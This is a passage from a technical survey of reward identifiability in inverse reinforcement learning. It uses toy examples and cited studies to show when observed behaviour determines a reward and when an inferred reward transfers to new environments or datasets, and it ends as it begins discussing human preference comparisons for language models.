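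A deadline can replace the second expert, even if the reward doesn't depend only on the state. Suppose the two-room task ends after a fixed number of steps and the reward does not change over time. On the last step, the expert's choice can't affect any later reward, so the expert presses each button half the time, and the observer learns that neither button is rewarding in itself. One step earlier, the expert heads for B 71% of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 0.9, which equals γ times the difference between the rooms' rewards, so B's reward must be 1 higher than A's. The expert's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, and this provides the variation that two discount factors provided before.

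*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) works out when the reward can be identified in deterministic environments. A reward is *weakly identifiable* if the data determine the differences in total reward between trajectories from the same starting state, and *strongly identifiable* if they determine the reward of every state and action up to a constant.

With deterministic transitions and a single starting state, weak identifiability always holds. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio between two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards. Without discounting, recovering individual rewards from the totals requires trajectories that supply as many linearly independent combinations of state-action pairs as there are pairs.

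Kim and colleagues replace that calculation with a simpler check. They draw a graph with a point for every state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. When every point can be reached from every other, the reward is strongly identifiable, given a long enough horizon, if and only if the graph is *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. In such a graph, there is some number of steps T₀ after which the agent could be at any point, and a horizon of 2T₀ is long enough. The nurse's alternating shifts fail this check because every cycle has even length.

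A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1 and makes the graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should let the mouse stand still. Their algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths in time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph.

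Cao and colleagues extend these results to random environments and to tasks with a known reward at the end. They also note that the expert's policy now depends on the time left, so the observer needs many separate runs of the task, whereas one long record is enough for an endless task. The expert must also know when the task ends, and the reward must stay the same until then.

### Variables the expert cannot influence

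Watching the driver from the first section in more environments does not reveal everything about her reward. Suppose an observer watches her while jams occur on 20% of mornings and again while they occur on 60%. From both records, the observer can tell how bad waiting in a jam is for her compared with being at work, and so can distinguish reward A from reward B, but cannot tell whether she enjoys being at home. She always leaves home and never returns, so a bonus that she receives there whichever route she takes never affects her choices.

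Rolland and colleagues prove more broadly that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant if the state contains an *exogenous* variable. An exogenous variable is a part of the state, such as the weather or a market price, whose next value depends only on its current value. The result holds even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment.

To see why, add a bonus c(e) that depends only on the value e of the exogenous variable. For each expert i, there is a function vᵢ with

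vᵢ(e) − γᵢEᵢ[vᵢ(e′)] = c(e),

because this is a set of linear equations with an invertible matrix. The expected value in it is the same for every action, so the bonus is a shaping term in every environment at once. A variable with m possible values therefore leaves at least m constants free, one for each value, where the observer would like only one.

Suppose the driver enjoys sunny mornings. An observer who watched commuters with her tastes in several climates could learn how much more unpleasant the lane becomes in the rain, since that affects which route they take, but not how much they enjoy the sun. This gap is harmless as long as nobody can influence the weather, but a similar gap could matter more in finance. The trades of an investor too small to move prices don't show whether she likes high prices for their own sake, so a reward inferred from those trades could mislead a fund large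 enough to move prices.

Kim and colleagues give an extreme example in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. An expert whose reward depends only on the state then chooses its actions uniformly at random. Even if one state's reward were 10 higher than every other state's, the expert would behave the same as under a constant reward.

In one of Rolland and colleagues' experiments, a random wind pushes the agent around the 100-cell grid. The state includes the wind direction, so there are 400 states. Each expert faces a different distribution of winds. Adding experts reduced the ambiguity in the reward until there were four. Further experts did not reduce it, and the reward remained unidentified. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this limit of four is related to the number of wind directions.

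The other example is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. Its state consists of the firm's capital and an exogenous productivity level, with 20 possible values each, for a total of 400 states. The two environments differed only in the volatility of productivity. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, which leaves 248 free directions in the reward instead of one. A separate constant for each productivity level accounts for 20 of them. Capital also follows the same rules in both environments, so shaping by any function of capital alone goes undetected, which brings the total to 39. Most of the ambiguity therefore doesn't come from the exogenous variable's 20 constants, and two environments that differ in a single parameter may be too similar.

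### Restricting the reward to a few features

The investment model becomes identifiable if the analyst knows more about the form of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a), and only the weights are unknown. To remain possible, a shaping must now also be a weighted sum of the features. Rolland and colleagues add rows to their matrix for this requirement and d columns for the weights. If some combination of features produces a constant reward, identification up to a constant requires a rank of 2n + d − 1. If no combination does, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly, including the constant, because adding a constant would give a reward that is not a weighted sum of the features.

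For the firm, they used three features: output, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The true weights were 1, 1 and −1. The rank rose to 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the reward exactly. Since they had generated the data from these features, the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the features are the right ones for a real firm. Someone studying a real firm would have to argue that its managers care about nothing else, not even the state of the economy for its own sake.

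Cao and colleagues find a similar benefit in a one-dimensional version of Kalman's control problem, with random noise and an entropy bonus. If the observer knows that the reward is a quadratic function of state and action, observing one expert determines the reward except for the constant and two other numbers. Observing a second expert with a different discount factor determines those two numbers.

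Choosing features by hand is not always possible. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that change over time and assume only that a small number of features, not known in advance, can express all of them. A matrix whose columns are the rewards at different times then has low rank, so they look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the expert's policy. Since that problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard approximation.

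Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a 25-cell grid in which an agent's desire to be at home or at a source of water varied over time. It recovered the two underlying features more cleanly than an earlier method. To make the comparison, they had to align the recovered features with the true ones, because many sets of features can express the same rewards. A preference for low rank also differs from the rank conditions above. It selects the simplest reward among those that fit, which is correct only if the true reward is that simple.

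### Do the experts share a reward?

Every result about two experts assumes that both have the same reward. This assumption can be partly tested with the equations. According to Cao and colleagues, if the environments are value-distinguishing, a reward consistent with both policies "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". Only 2n − 1 of the nk equations are independent, so a solution exists only if the data satisfy nk − 2n + 1 further conditions. The random problems with 18 states and 5 actions have 55 such conditions, and two experts with unrelated rewards would almost certainly violate some of them.

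The test is much weaker when there are few actions, and the two rooms provide only one condition. For experts with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the log-odds of heading for B may differ between the rooms, but the difference must be the same for both experts. If the first expert heads for B 71% of the time from either room, while the second does so 62% of the time from A and 80% from B, no shared reward exists.

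Now suppose that the second expert values B at 2 instead of 1. It heads for B 73% of the time from either room, so the data pass the test. The equations have exactly one solution up to a constant, and it belongs to neither expert:

| | First expert | Second expert | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch in A | 0 | 0 | 1.125 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 2 | 0.875 |
| Switch in B | 1 | 2 | −0.25 |

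If someone then swaps the wires, an agent with γ = 0.9 and the inferred reward will stay in A forever, collecting 1.125 for each press of "switch", although both experts prefer B. The same error occurs if both experts value B at 1 but the second has λ = 0.5 and the observer assumes λ = 1 for both. An observer who assumed that rewards depend only on the room would notice the problem, because they would infer from the first expert's behaviour that B is worth 1 more than A and from the second's that it is worth 2 more.

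Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single expert could stand in for several if its environment changes over time while its reward does not, which they consider common in economics and finance. This works only if the expert also adapts to each change. If the expert in the two rooms doesn't notice that someone has swapped the wires, it will keep pressing the same buttons with the same probabilities. The only reward that explains identical behaviour under both wirings is log π, up to a constant, so the observer would conclude that the expert likes those particular buttons.

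Shehab and colleagues present an algorithm that checks whether one person's reward has stayed the same. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as an unchanging reward can explain the behaviour within it. When no such reward can, the algorithm records a change and begins a new interval. They prove that it finds the smallest number of changes consistent with the policy. To allow for errors in an estimated policy, they accept any reward that fits within a margin based on the amount of data.

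In one experiment on a 25-cell grid, the reward changed five times over 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes. With estimated policies, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. Less data means wider margins, so a single reward can fit behaviour that several different rewards produced. Unless the dataset is very large, finding one reward that fits all the experts' behaviour is only weak evidence that they share a reward.

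## When is a partly determined reward good enough elsewhere?

A hospital that wants to compare two treatment protocols by its physicians' own objective needs only the difference in value between the protocols. The physicians' choices determine that difference, even though they don't fully determine the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves this for entropy-regularised experts when the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Any reward that fits the physicians' choices gives the same difference, including log π, as in the two rooms. The hospital can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict treatments from patients' conditions and evaluate both protocols using the logarithm of the predicted probabilities as the reward.

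Because the differences in value between all policies are correct, the best policy within a limit on drug spending is correct too. According to the same paper, the exact reward is needed when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, and for interpreting the reward itself.

### When another expert would add no information

The observer may not need the exact reward, even under new dynamics. Suppose two experts leave some shapings of the reward undetermined. If none of these shapings would change the expert's policy in a third environment, every reward that fits the two experts leads to the right policy there. Observing an expert in the third environment would then add no information about the reward.

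Rolland and colleagues check this by comparing the ranks of the matrices from the previous section. With n states, the two-expert matrix has rank 2n minus the number of independent shapings that neither expert rules out, and the three-expert matrix has rank 3n minus the number that none of the three rules out. Rewards inferred from the old environments therefore generalise to the new one exactly when the three-expert rank exceeds the two-expert rank by n. If the difference is greater than n, some reward fits both experts but gives a suboptimal policy in the new environment. The calculation requires the new environment's dynamics and discount factor, but no expert there.

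In Rolland and colleagues' windy grid, four experts did not identify the reward for the 400 states, but the remaining ambiguity was harmless. An agent trained on the recovered reward, under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced, learned the same policy as an agent trained on the true reward. The remaining ambiguity includes a separate bonus for each wind direction, which does not affect the choice of policy because no policy can change how often the wind blows in each direction.

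The investing firm passes the same test. Observing it at productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 left 248 free directions in the reward, including the constant, but any reward that fits both sets of observations predicts the firm's behaviour at a volatility of 0.6. This is a large change, but in a single parameter. Capital depreciates at the same rate in all three environments, so shaping the reward by a function of capital doesn't affect behaviour in any of them. Under a new depreciation rate, the same shaping would generally change behaviour, so a reward that perfectly predicted the effect of volatility could fail.

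Rolland and colleagues also ask when observing two experts who differ only in discount factor is enough to predict the behaviour of a third with any other discount factor. It is enough for one action to commute with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action leads to the same distribution over states. The third expert then collects any bonus still in doubt at the same rate whatever it does. Moves on a grid commute except at the edges, where a wall can block a move in one order but not the other. The grid still passed the rank test, so the condition is not necessary.

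### When the policies are only estimates

The rank test assumes that the experts' policies are known exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs two environments that pass the test but still mislead an observer who has only demonstrations.

The true reward is again 1 per step in B and 0 in A, with γ = 0.9. The reversed reward is −1 per step in B and 0 in A. In the first environment, both buttons lead to A 75% of the time from either room. In the second, both lead to A 25% of the time, except that one button in A raises this chance by a small amount β. In the first environment, an expert with either reward presses each button half the time, because both buttons have the same effect. In the second, with β = 0.01, the expert presses the special button in A 49.8% of the time under the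 true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. An observer would need roughly 50,000 presses in A for that gap to reach two standard errors.

The rank is 3 for every β above zero, so exact policies would rule out the reversed reward. An observer with a realistic amount of data could easily accept it. Suppose an agent then uses it in a new environment where B has no exit, and where one button in A stays put while the other leads to B. The agent stays in A on 96% of its presses there. Averaged over the two starting rooms, its return, including the entropy bonus, is 4.81 below the best possible. (The paper's printed formula for the new dynamics describes a different wiring, under which the loss would be about 1.1. The reported 4.81 matches the wiring given here.)

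To measure how different two environments are, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use principal angles. In the space of all rewards, the shapings that are invisible in an environment form a flat subspace with n dimensions, like a line or a plane through the origin. Call these subspaces U and U′ for the two environments. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in U and any direction in U′. Each later angle comes from the same search, restricted to directions perpendicular to those already found:

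cos θᵢ = the largest value of ⟨v, w⟩ over unit vectors v in U and w in U′ that are perpendicular to the earlier choices.

The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is positive exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger angle means the condition holds by a wider margin.

Their first theorem covers two experts in different environments. Let ε̂ be the most regret that either expert would have if the inferred reward were the true one. A policy trained on the inferred reward then has a true regret, in any environment with the same states and actions, of at most

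ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ depend on the discount factor, the type of randomness bonus and the range of possible rewards. Regret here includes the bonus.

The proof is mostly geometric. If the first expert is nearly optimal under the inferred reward, that reward lies in a thin slab around the rewards that fit this expert exactly. The second expert gives another slab, and the inferred reward must lie where the two overlap. If the slabs cross at a wide angle, the overlap is small and the inferred reward is close to the true one. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, and a reward at its far end can be far from the true one, as the reversed reward is in the counterexample.

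The table gives the second angle, θ₂, for several pairs of two-room environments and the factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) by which it multiplies the error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the same γ for both experts, but the angle is just as easy to calculate when γ differs.

| Pair of environments | Second principal angle | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, original and swapped wires | 84° | 2.2 |
| Original wires, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 | 15° | 56 |
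| Original wires, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.89 | 0.3° | 130,000 |
| The counterexample with β = 0.01 | 0.4° | 98,000 |

All four pairs have rank 3. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm for finding a reward under which all the experts are nearly optimal. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with 1/ε̂², so other things being equal, the guarantee would require about 600 times as many demonstrations for the pair at 15° as for the pair at 84°.

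The angle is better for comparing pairs of environments than for certifying a reward, because the other constants are enormous. With swapped wires, λ = 1, rewards between −1 and 1 and an even chance of starting in either room, the full formula multiplies ε̂ by about 3 × 10¹⁸. Replacing the usual entropy bonus with a Tsallis entropy bonus reduces this to about 4 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large, and leave open whether smaller ones are possible. For more than two experts, they apply the bound to the pair with the widest angle. This gives no guarantee when three experts together determine the reward but no two of them do.

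Their experiments support the ordering the theorem predicts. They observed two experts on a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and varied the chance of a gust from 1% to 100%. A higher chance of a gust widened the second angle, brought the inferred reward closer to the true one, and reduced regret in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but rearranged controls.

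### Transfer to similar dynamics

With a single expert and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer to all nearby dynamics is impossible, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work. Their second theorem gives an approximate guarantee. It uses the largest principal angle between the expert's environment and the new one, and bounds the regret by

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²θ_max,

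where D is the greatest distance between two rewards that the observer considers possible. Further demonstrations reduce only ε̂. The other term stays where it is until the observer watches a different environment or rules out some rewards in advance.

Two environments are therefore good to learn from when the second angle between them is large, and transfer to a new environment is safe when the largest angle between it and the observed one is small. For the commuting driver, raising the chance of a jam from 20% to 30% gives a largest angle of 5°, and raising it to 60% gives 18°. Reward B, which penalised the main road instead of the jam, still led to the right road at 30% but led to the wrong one at 60%. A small angle limits the size of the loss but doesn't guarantee the right choice. If the lane took 14 minutes instead of 16, B would lead to the wrong road even at 30%, with a loss of 1.4.

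Both theorems require an expert whose choice probabilities reveal its margins. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to prove for optimal experts without a smaller class of rewards or further assumptions about which rewards are feasible.

### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain

If the new environment is too different, someone still has to choose a policy. Most methods pick one reward that fits the data and plan with it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the chosen reward is not guaranteed to be a good stand-in for the true one, and that these methods do not estimate how much worse the agent might perform as a result. In the two-room example, every normalisation in the earlier table produced an agent that stayed in A after the rewiring and earned 0 instead of 9.

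Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy that minimises the greatest possible regret over all rewards that fit. This requires a limit on the rewards, because shaping can otherwise make the worst case arbitrarily bad for every policy. Suppose all rewards in the two rooms lie between −1 and 1, and the agent starts in A after the rewiring. Staying in A is then better under some rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, and going to B is better under others. An agent that always stays could lose up to 18.5, and one that always goes up to 19.4. Going to B with a probability of 49% and otherwise staying in A limits the loss to 9.5. Under the true reward, this policy earns 4.4 on average, about half the maximum.

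They call the worst-case loss of the most cautious choice the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given use. With an uninformativeness of 9.5, the expert's behaviour gives little guidance on what to do in the rewired rooms, and the observer should look for more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. The same data have an uninformativeness of zero for comparing two policies under the original wiring, because every candidate reward gives the same difference between them. If the expert is optimal, that difference may vary between candidates even under the original wiring. If it could be anything from 0 to 10, the cautious estimate is 5, with an error of up to 5.

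A cautious policy gives up some reward, and finding one for a new environment is computationally hard in general, because searching for the worst reward means maximising a convex function. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles the easier task of comparing two given policies. The result also depends on the limits placed on the reward, and the expert's behaviour doesn't justify one set of limits over another.

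Averaging avoids the computationally demanding search. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derive this average, which they call the centroid, for each standard type of expert. They show that a uniform average over rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others even without any data. They therefore limit the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself, which gives every policy the same weight in the expert's environment.

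For an optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is log π, up to a constant and a scale. An observer can estimate both from demonstrations without knowing the dynamics, and planning with either one in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward.

They are much less convincing in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a grid where every arrow button moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies favoured the buttons that the expert had pressed in each cell, even though those buttons now led elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that plans with log π in the rewired rooms keeps pressing "switch" in A, as the expert mostly did, and never leaves. Neutrality matters most in a new environment, but the equal weighting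 of policies may not hold under new dynamics either, so there is much less reason to consider the average neutral there.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) accept one normalised reward and try to transfer it with less statistical error. They assume an expert's demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary transitions, without rewards, from a target environment. They solve the equations for both environments together, which adds a correction to the target equation that cancels, to first order, the error left over from fitting the source equations. That error would pass into the target's reward if the reward were estimated from the source and then treated as exact when planning in the target. The correction does not remove errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

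The method is called minimax because it looks for functions that minimise the largest violation of the equations that any test function can reveal. It does not guard against the worst reward. With unlimited data, the joint method and the two-step procedure give the same answer, so a normalisation that is wrong for the new environment makes both wrong in the same way. With "stay" fixed at zero, for example, both would produce the reward that trapped the agent in A. The joint method also requires the source data to cover the states and actions that the best policy visits in the target environment.

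Hao and colleagues tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. In the setting with the least randomness in the target policy, the mean squared error in the estimated state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The two-step procedure's large errors in the values rarely changed which treatment looked best.

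### Games

In a game, an agent's reward depends on what other agents do, and the others may change their behaviour once they learn its reward. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study two-player games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader needs a reward that predicts the follower's responses well enough for the leader to choose a good policy, even if it isn't the follower's exact reward. They call this property *strategic identifiability*.

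Suppose rangers patrol either the north or the south of a park each day, and a poacher who knows how often they visit each area chooses where to hunt. One possible poacher avoids patrols, with a reward of −1 in the patrolled area and 1 in the other. Another follows patrols because they stay close to the animals, so the rewards are reversed. If the rangers divide their days equally, both poachers go north half the time, and no number of observations can distinguish them. If the rangers instead patrol the north every day to protect it, the first poacher goes north 12% of the time and the second 88%, assuming an entropy bonus of λ = 1.

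The follower responds to its average reward under the leader's policy. Writing μ(a) for the probability that the leader takes action a, and r(a, b) for the follower's reward when it answers with action b, the follower chooses b in proportion to

exp(Σ μ(a) r(a, b)/λ).

In the park, the poacher's choices under one patrol schedule therefore give one equation with two unknowns: how much the poacher prefers north to south when the patrol is in the north, and how much when it is in the south. Any fixed schedule leaves one of these unknowns, or some combination of them, undetermined. A second schedule would determine both, just as observing an expert under different dynamics can determine what the first expert's behavior did not.

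Bergerault and colleagues prove that such gaps can matter for the leader's decisions. In some games, if the leader uses only one policy while observing, whichever it is, no method can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss will fall below a certain positive level, even with unlimited observations. The leader must vary its policy to learn more. If it chooses informative policies as it goes, its loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√K after K observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

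On realistic anti-poaching games, their adaptive method did about as well as or better than every alternative, including methods that learned from players already at a known equilibrium. A real ranger service would not have such players to learn from. The theory assumes that the leader knows how random the follower's choices are and which features the follower's reward depends on. It also covers only games without states, where the follower has no future to plan for. Two problems remain open: how a leader should explore when its actions also change the state of the game, and how it should then estimate the follower's reward.

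## Which states and actions must the data cover?

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what the expert would do in every state. A real dataset contains only the states an agent reached and the actions it took there. In the two-room example, an optimal expert that starts in B stays there, so its record contains one state and one action, however long it runs.

How much an observer can learn about room A from this record depends on what they know about the buttons. Suppose the observer knows where every button leads and that both buttons in B earn 1. Staying in B then returns 10. Moving to A and staying there would return 1 + 9x, where x is the reward for "stay" in A, and this exceeds 10 if x is greater than 1. Moving to A and coming straight back would return 9.1 + 0.9y, where y is the reward for "switch" in A, and this exceeds 10 if y is greater than 1. Since the expert never leaves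 B, each reward in A must be at most 1. The true values are 0, but −1,000 would fit the record equally well.

Now suppose nobody has ever pressed "switch" in B. The button might lead back to B, in which case the expert's decision not to press it would have nothing to do with A. Rewards of 1,000 in A would then also be consistent with the data. The expert behaves as before, but the observer no longer knows what the expert turned down. Demonstrations show which action the expert chose, but the observer needs exploration data to learn where the other actions would have led.

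### Rewards that fit an incomplete record

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) work out what an observer can conclude from two fixed datasets. One contains demonstrations from an optimal expert that uses a single action in each state. The other contains exploration data from a policy that sometimes takes the expert's actions and may take others. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, but the two rooms illustrate the same points.

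The older definition of the feasible reward set, from Metelli and colleagues, requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state. An observer who has seen the expert only in B can't apply this definition, however much data they have, because it depends on what the expert would do in A. Under the true reward, switching out of A returns 9 and staying returns 0, so the true reward belongs to the set if the expert would switch but not if the expert would stay.

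Lazzati and colleagues therefore require only that a reward give the expert's policy the highest possible return from the states where the task starts. They prove that this is the same as requiring the expert's action to be optimal in every state the expert reaches, whatever the expert would do elsewhere. The new set of rewards contains the old one, and the observer can work out the new set without knowing the expert's choices in A.

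The looser definition gives no guarantee for an agent that starts somewhere else. A reward of 0.95 for "stay" in A and 0 for "switch" belongs to the new set, since neither number exceeds 1. An agent with this reward that starts in B does as well as the expert by staying there. If it starts in A, it also stays, because under this reward staying returns 9.5 and moving to B returns 9. Its true return is then 0.

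Even the new set depends on where every action leads, including actions that appear in neither dataset. Lazzati and colleagues deal with this by giving the observer two sets to estimate:

- **The sub-feasible set** contains the rewards that fit the expert under all dynamics consistent with the data.
- **The super-feasible set** contains the rewards that fit under at least one possible version of the dynamics.

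The true feasible set lies between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no data from the same two policies could support tighter limits. If the exploration data cover every state and action, all three sets coincide. In the two rooms, if "switch" in B is untried and both rewards in B are known to be 1, the sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are at most 1 for both buttons in A. The super-feasible set contains every possible reward for A, so the observer can confirm that some rewards fit but can't rule any out.

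### Why demonstrations alone favour copying

Without exploration data, the sub-feasible set may exclude the true reward. Suppose jams occur on 60% of mornings, so an optimal driver always takes the back lane. Her true reward is −10 for the main road and −16 for the lane. She takes the lane, even though it is slower, because she would probably have to wait in a jam on the main road.

An observer who sees only her trips doesn't know where the main road leads. It might lead straight to work, in which case avoiding it would be a mistake under her true reward. The observer therefore cannot confirm that her true reward fits. Lazzati and colleagues prove a general form of this limit. With demonstrations alone, every reward in the sub-feasible set gives the expert's action an immediate reward at least as high as any other action's in the same state.

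A reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else always passes this test. An agent with that reward would only copy the expert, even if the jams cleared. Lazzati and colleagues note that this limitation brings IRL close to behavioural cloning, which imitates actions without inferring a reward.

A few trips on the main road would solve the problem. Once the observer knows where an untaken action leads, and that the expert's action leads somewhere different, the sub-feasible set includes rewards that are higher for the untaken action. If the exploration data also show what happens after a jam, the driver's true reward is one of these rewards.

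### How many demonstrations and how much exploration

Lazzati and colleagues' bounds require very different amounts of demonstration and exploration data. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, one visit shows which action it takes, so the demonstrations only need to include each state the expert reaches at least once. If the rarest of these states appears in 1% of runs, about 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it. More precise conclusions about the reward don't require more demonstrations.

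They require more exploration data because the observer has to estimate transition probabilities. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the amount needed.

Estimation error can also make the observer wrongly accept or reject a reward. Suppose a colleague of the driver tries the main road on 50 mornings and meets a jam on 30. The observer knows that the main road costs 10 and the lane 16, but not how much the driver dislikes the jam. Let p be the chance of a jam and c the cost of waiting in it. Always taking the lane is optimal when 10 + 0.9pc is at least 16. With the estimate p = 0.6, c must be at least 11.1. But the true chance of a jam could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%, so the true minimum for c could be anywhere from 9.0 to 14.5.

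Lazzati and colleagues' main algorithm, PIRLO, handles this with a form of pessimism. It puts a reward in the estimated sub-feasible set only if the reward fits under all the dynamics that are plausible given the data, and removes a reward from the estimated super-feasible set only if it fits under none of them. In the example, costs above 14.5 fit, costs below 9.0 do not, and those in between remain undecided. With high probability, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates, even when the dataset is small.

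To check a candidate reward, PIRLO compares the lowest plausible Q-value of the expert's action with the highest plausible Q-value of each alternative. The two values may assume different dynamics, which makes the check faster but more likely to leave a reward undecided. It also adds a term to the data requirement that grows with the sixth power of the task's length. Lazzati and colleagues have not shown whether a better algorithm could avoid this extra term. An analyst can also use PIRLO to test a reward from another IRL method, as they did with highway driving data.

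### Possible events that almost never happen

An entropy-regularised expert takes every action with nonzero probability, so it doesn't leave the same gaps. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that, in a task with a fixed number of steps, two rewards give such an expert the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by changes on events that have probability zero, or both. Even an observer who knows the complete distribution can't distinguish rewards that differ only in these ways.

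They also prove that all entropy-regularised experts in the same environment assign probability zero to the same events, whatever their rewards. With finitely many states and actions, these are the events that no policy could produce. If the building had a third room behind a locked door, no one could infer the reward there from any record of behaviour, but this would matter only if the door were later unlocked.

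An event with positive probability can still be too rare to appear in any real dataset. The driver from the first section prefers the main road to the lane by 2.4. With λ = 2.4, she takes the lane on 27% of mornings. With λ = 0.2, she takes it about once in 163,000 mornings. The complete distribution would determine her margin in both cases, but in the second case she would probably never take the lane in a lifetime of trips.

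Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this kind of weakness for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They calculate the curvature, or how sharply the fit to the expert worsens as the weights move away from their best values, in the direction where it worsens most slowly. The data cannot determine the weights if the fit doesn't worsen at all in that direction, and if it worsens only slightly, the weights are identifiable but hard to estimate. Their main error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, but it applies only once n exceeds a threshold that rises as the curvature falls.

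For a single choice between the two roads, with only the margin unknown, the threshold in mornings is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of taking the lane. This expression is about 5 for λ = 2.4 and 163,000 for λ = 0.2, and the same constant multiplies both. Every action has positive probability in both cases, so checking only whether the expert could take an action would miss the difference.

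The bound does not require the expert to visit every state often, although the same authors' earlier results on recovering a reward's weights did. For example, if a driver dislikes each minute of driving equally on every road, an observer can learn how much she dislikes it from the roads she uses and apply that to a road she has never taken. This works only if the features are right. If she also dislikes potholes, and only the unused road has them, the estimate for that road will be wrong.

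### The concentrability coefficient

Whether a gap in the data matters also depends on which policy someone wants to evaluate. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio between how often a policy π visits a state and takes an action there and how often the data do:

C(π) = max over s and a of d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a),

where d_π gives the policy's frequencies and μ gives those of the data. If a policy spends 50% of its time on a state and action that make up 1% of the data, and no other ratio is larger, the coefficient is 50. If the policy ever uses a state and action that the data never contain, the coefficient is infinite.

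The average error of a reward estimate under π is at most C(π) times its average error in the data, because switching from the data to the policy raises each error's weight by a factor of at most C(π). Suppose the estimate is off by 2 on the pair that makes up 1% of the data, and exact everywhere else. The average error in the data is 0.02. Under the policy that uses this pair half the time, the average error is 1, or 50 times as large.

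A driver takes the lane on 1% of mornings and the main road on the rest. The policy of always taking the main road has a coefficient of about 1, while the policy of always taking the lane has a coefficient of 100. Her log is therefore good evidence about the main road and weak evidence about the lane.

Requiring a low coefficient for every policy is very demanding. A policy can spend at most all of its time on one state-action pair, so the coefficient for every policy is at most 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the frequency of the rarest pair in the data. Similarly, Lazzati and colleagues bound the loss from using an inferred reward by 2/μ_min times their measure of average reward error. If the rarest pair makes up 1% of the exploration data, the loss could be as much as 200 times that error.

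Covering one good policy is often enough if the planner is pessimistic. Such a planner calculates each policy's worst value over all the rewards and dynamics that are consistent with the data, and chooses the policy whose worst value is highest. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. The chosen policy's true value is at least its worst value, provided that the truth is among the possibilities considered.
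2. Its worst value is at least as high as that of any other policy, including a well-covered target policy.
3. The target's worst value is close to its true value, because the data leave little uncertainty about it.

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as the target, even if the data contain almost no information about most other policies. A planner that used only its best estimate could choose a poorly covered policy whose value it greatly overestimated.

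Demonstrations cover the expert's own policy by construction, which partly explains why imitation in the same environment needs so little exploration. If the environment changes, the best policy may depend on actions the expert avoided, and pessimism cannot make up for their absence from the data. If the data cover only mediocre policies, the chosen policy is guaranteed only to be about as good as those.

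### When people label the data by comparing responses

Developers of language models usually collect exploration data first and ask people to judge it afterwards. A model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, treat each complete response as a single action. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that the person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

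exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

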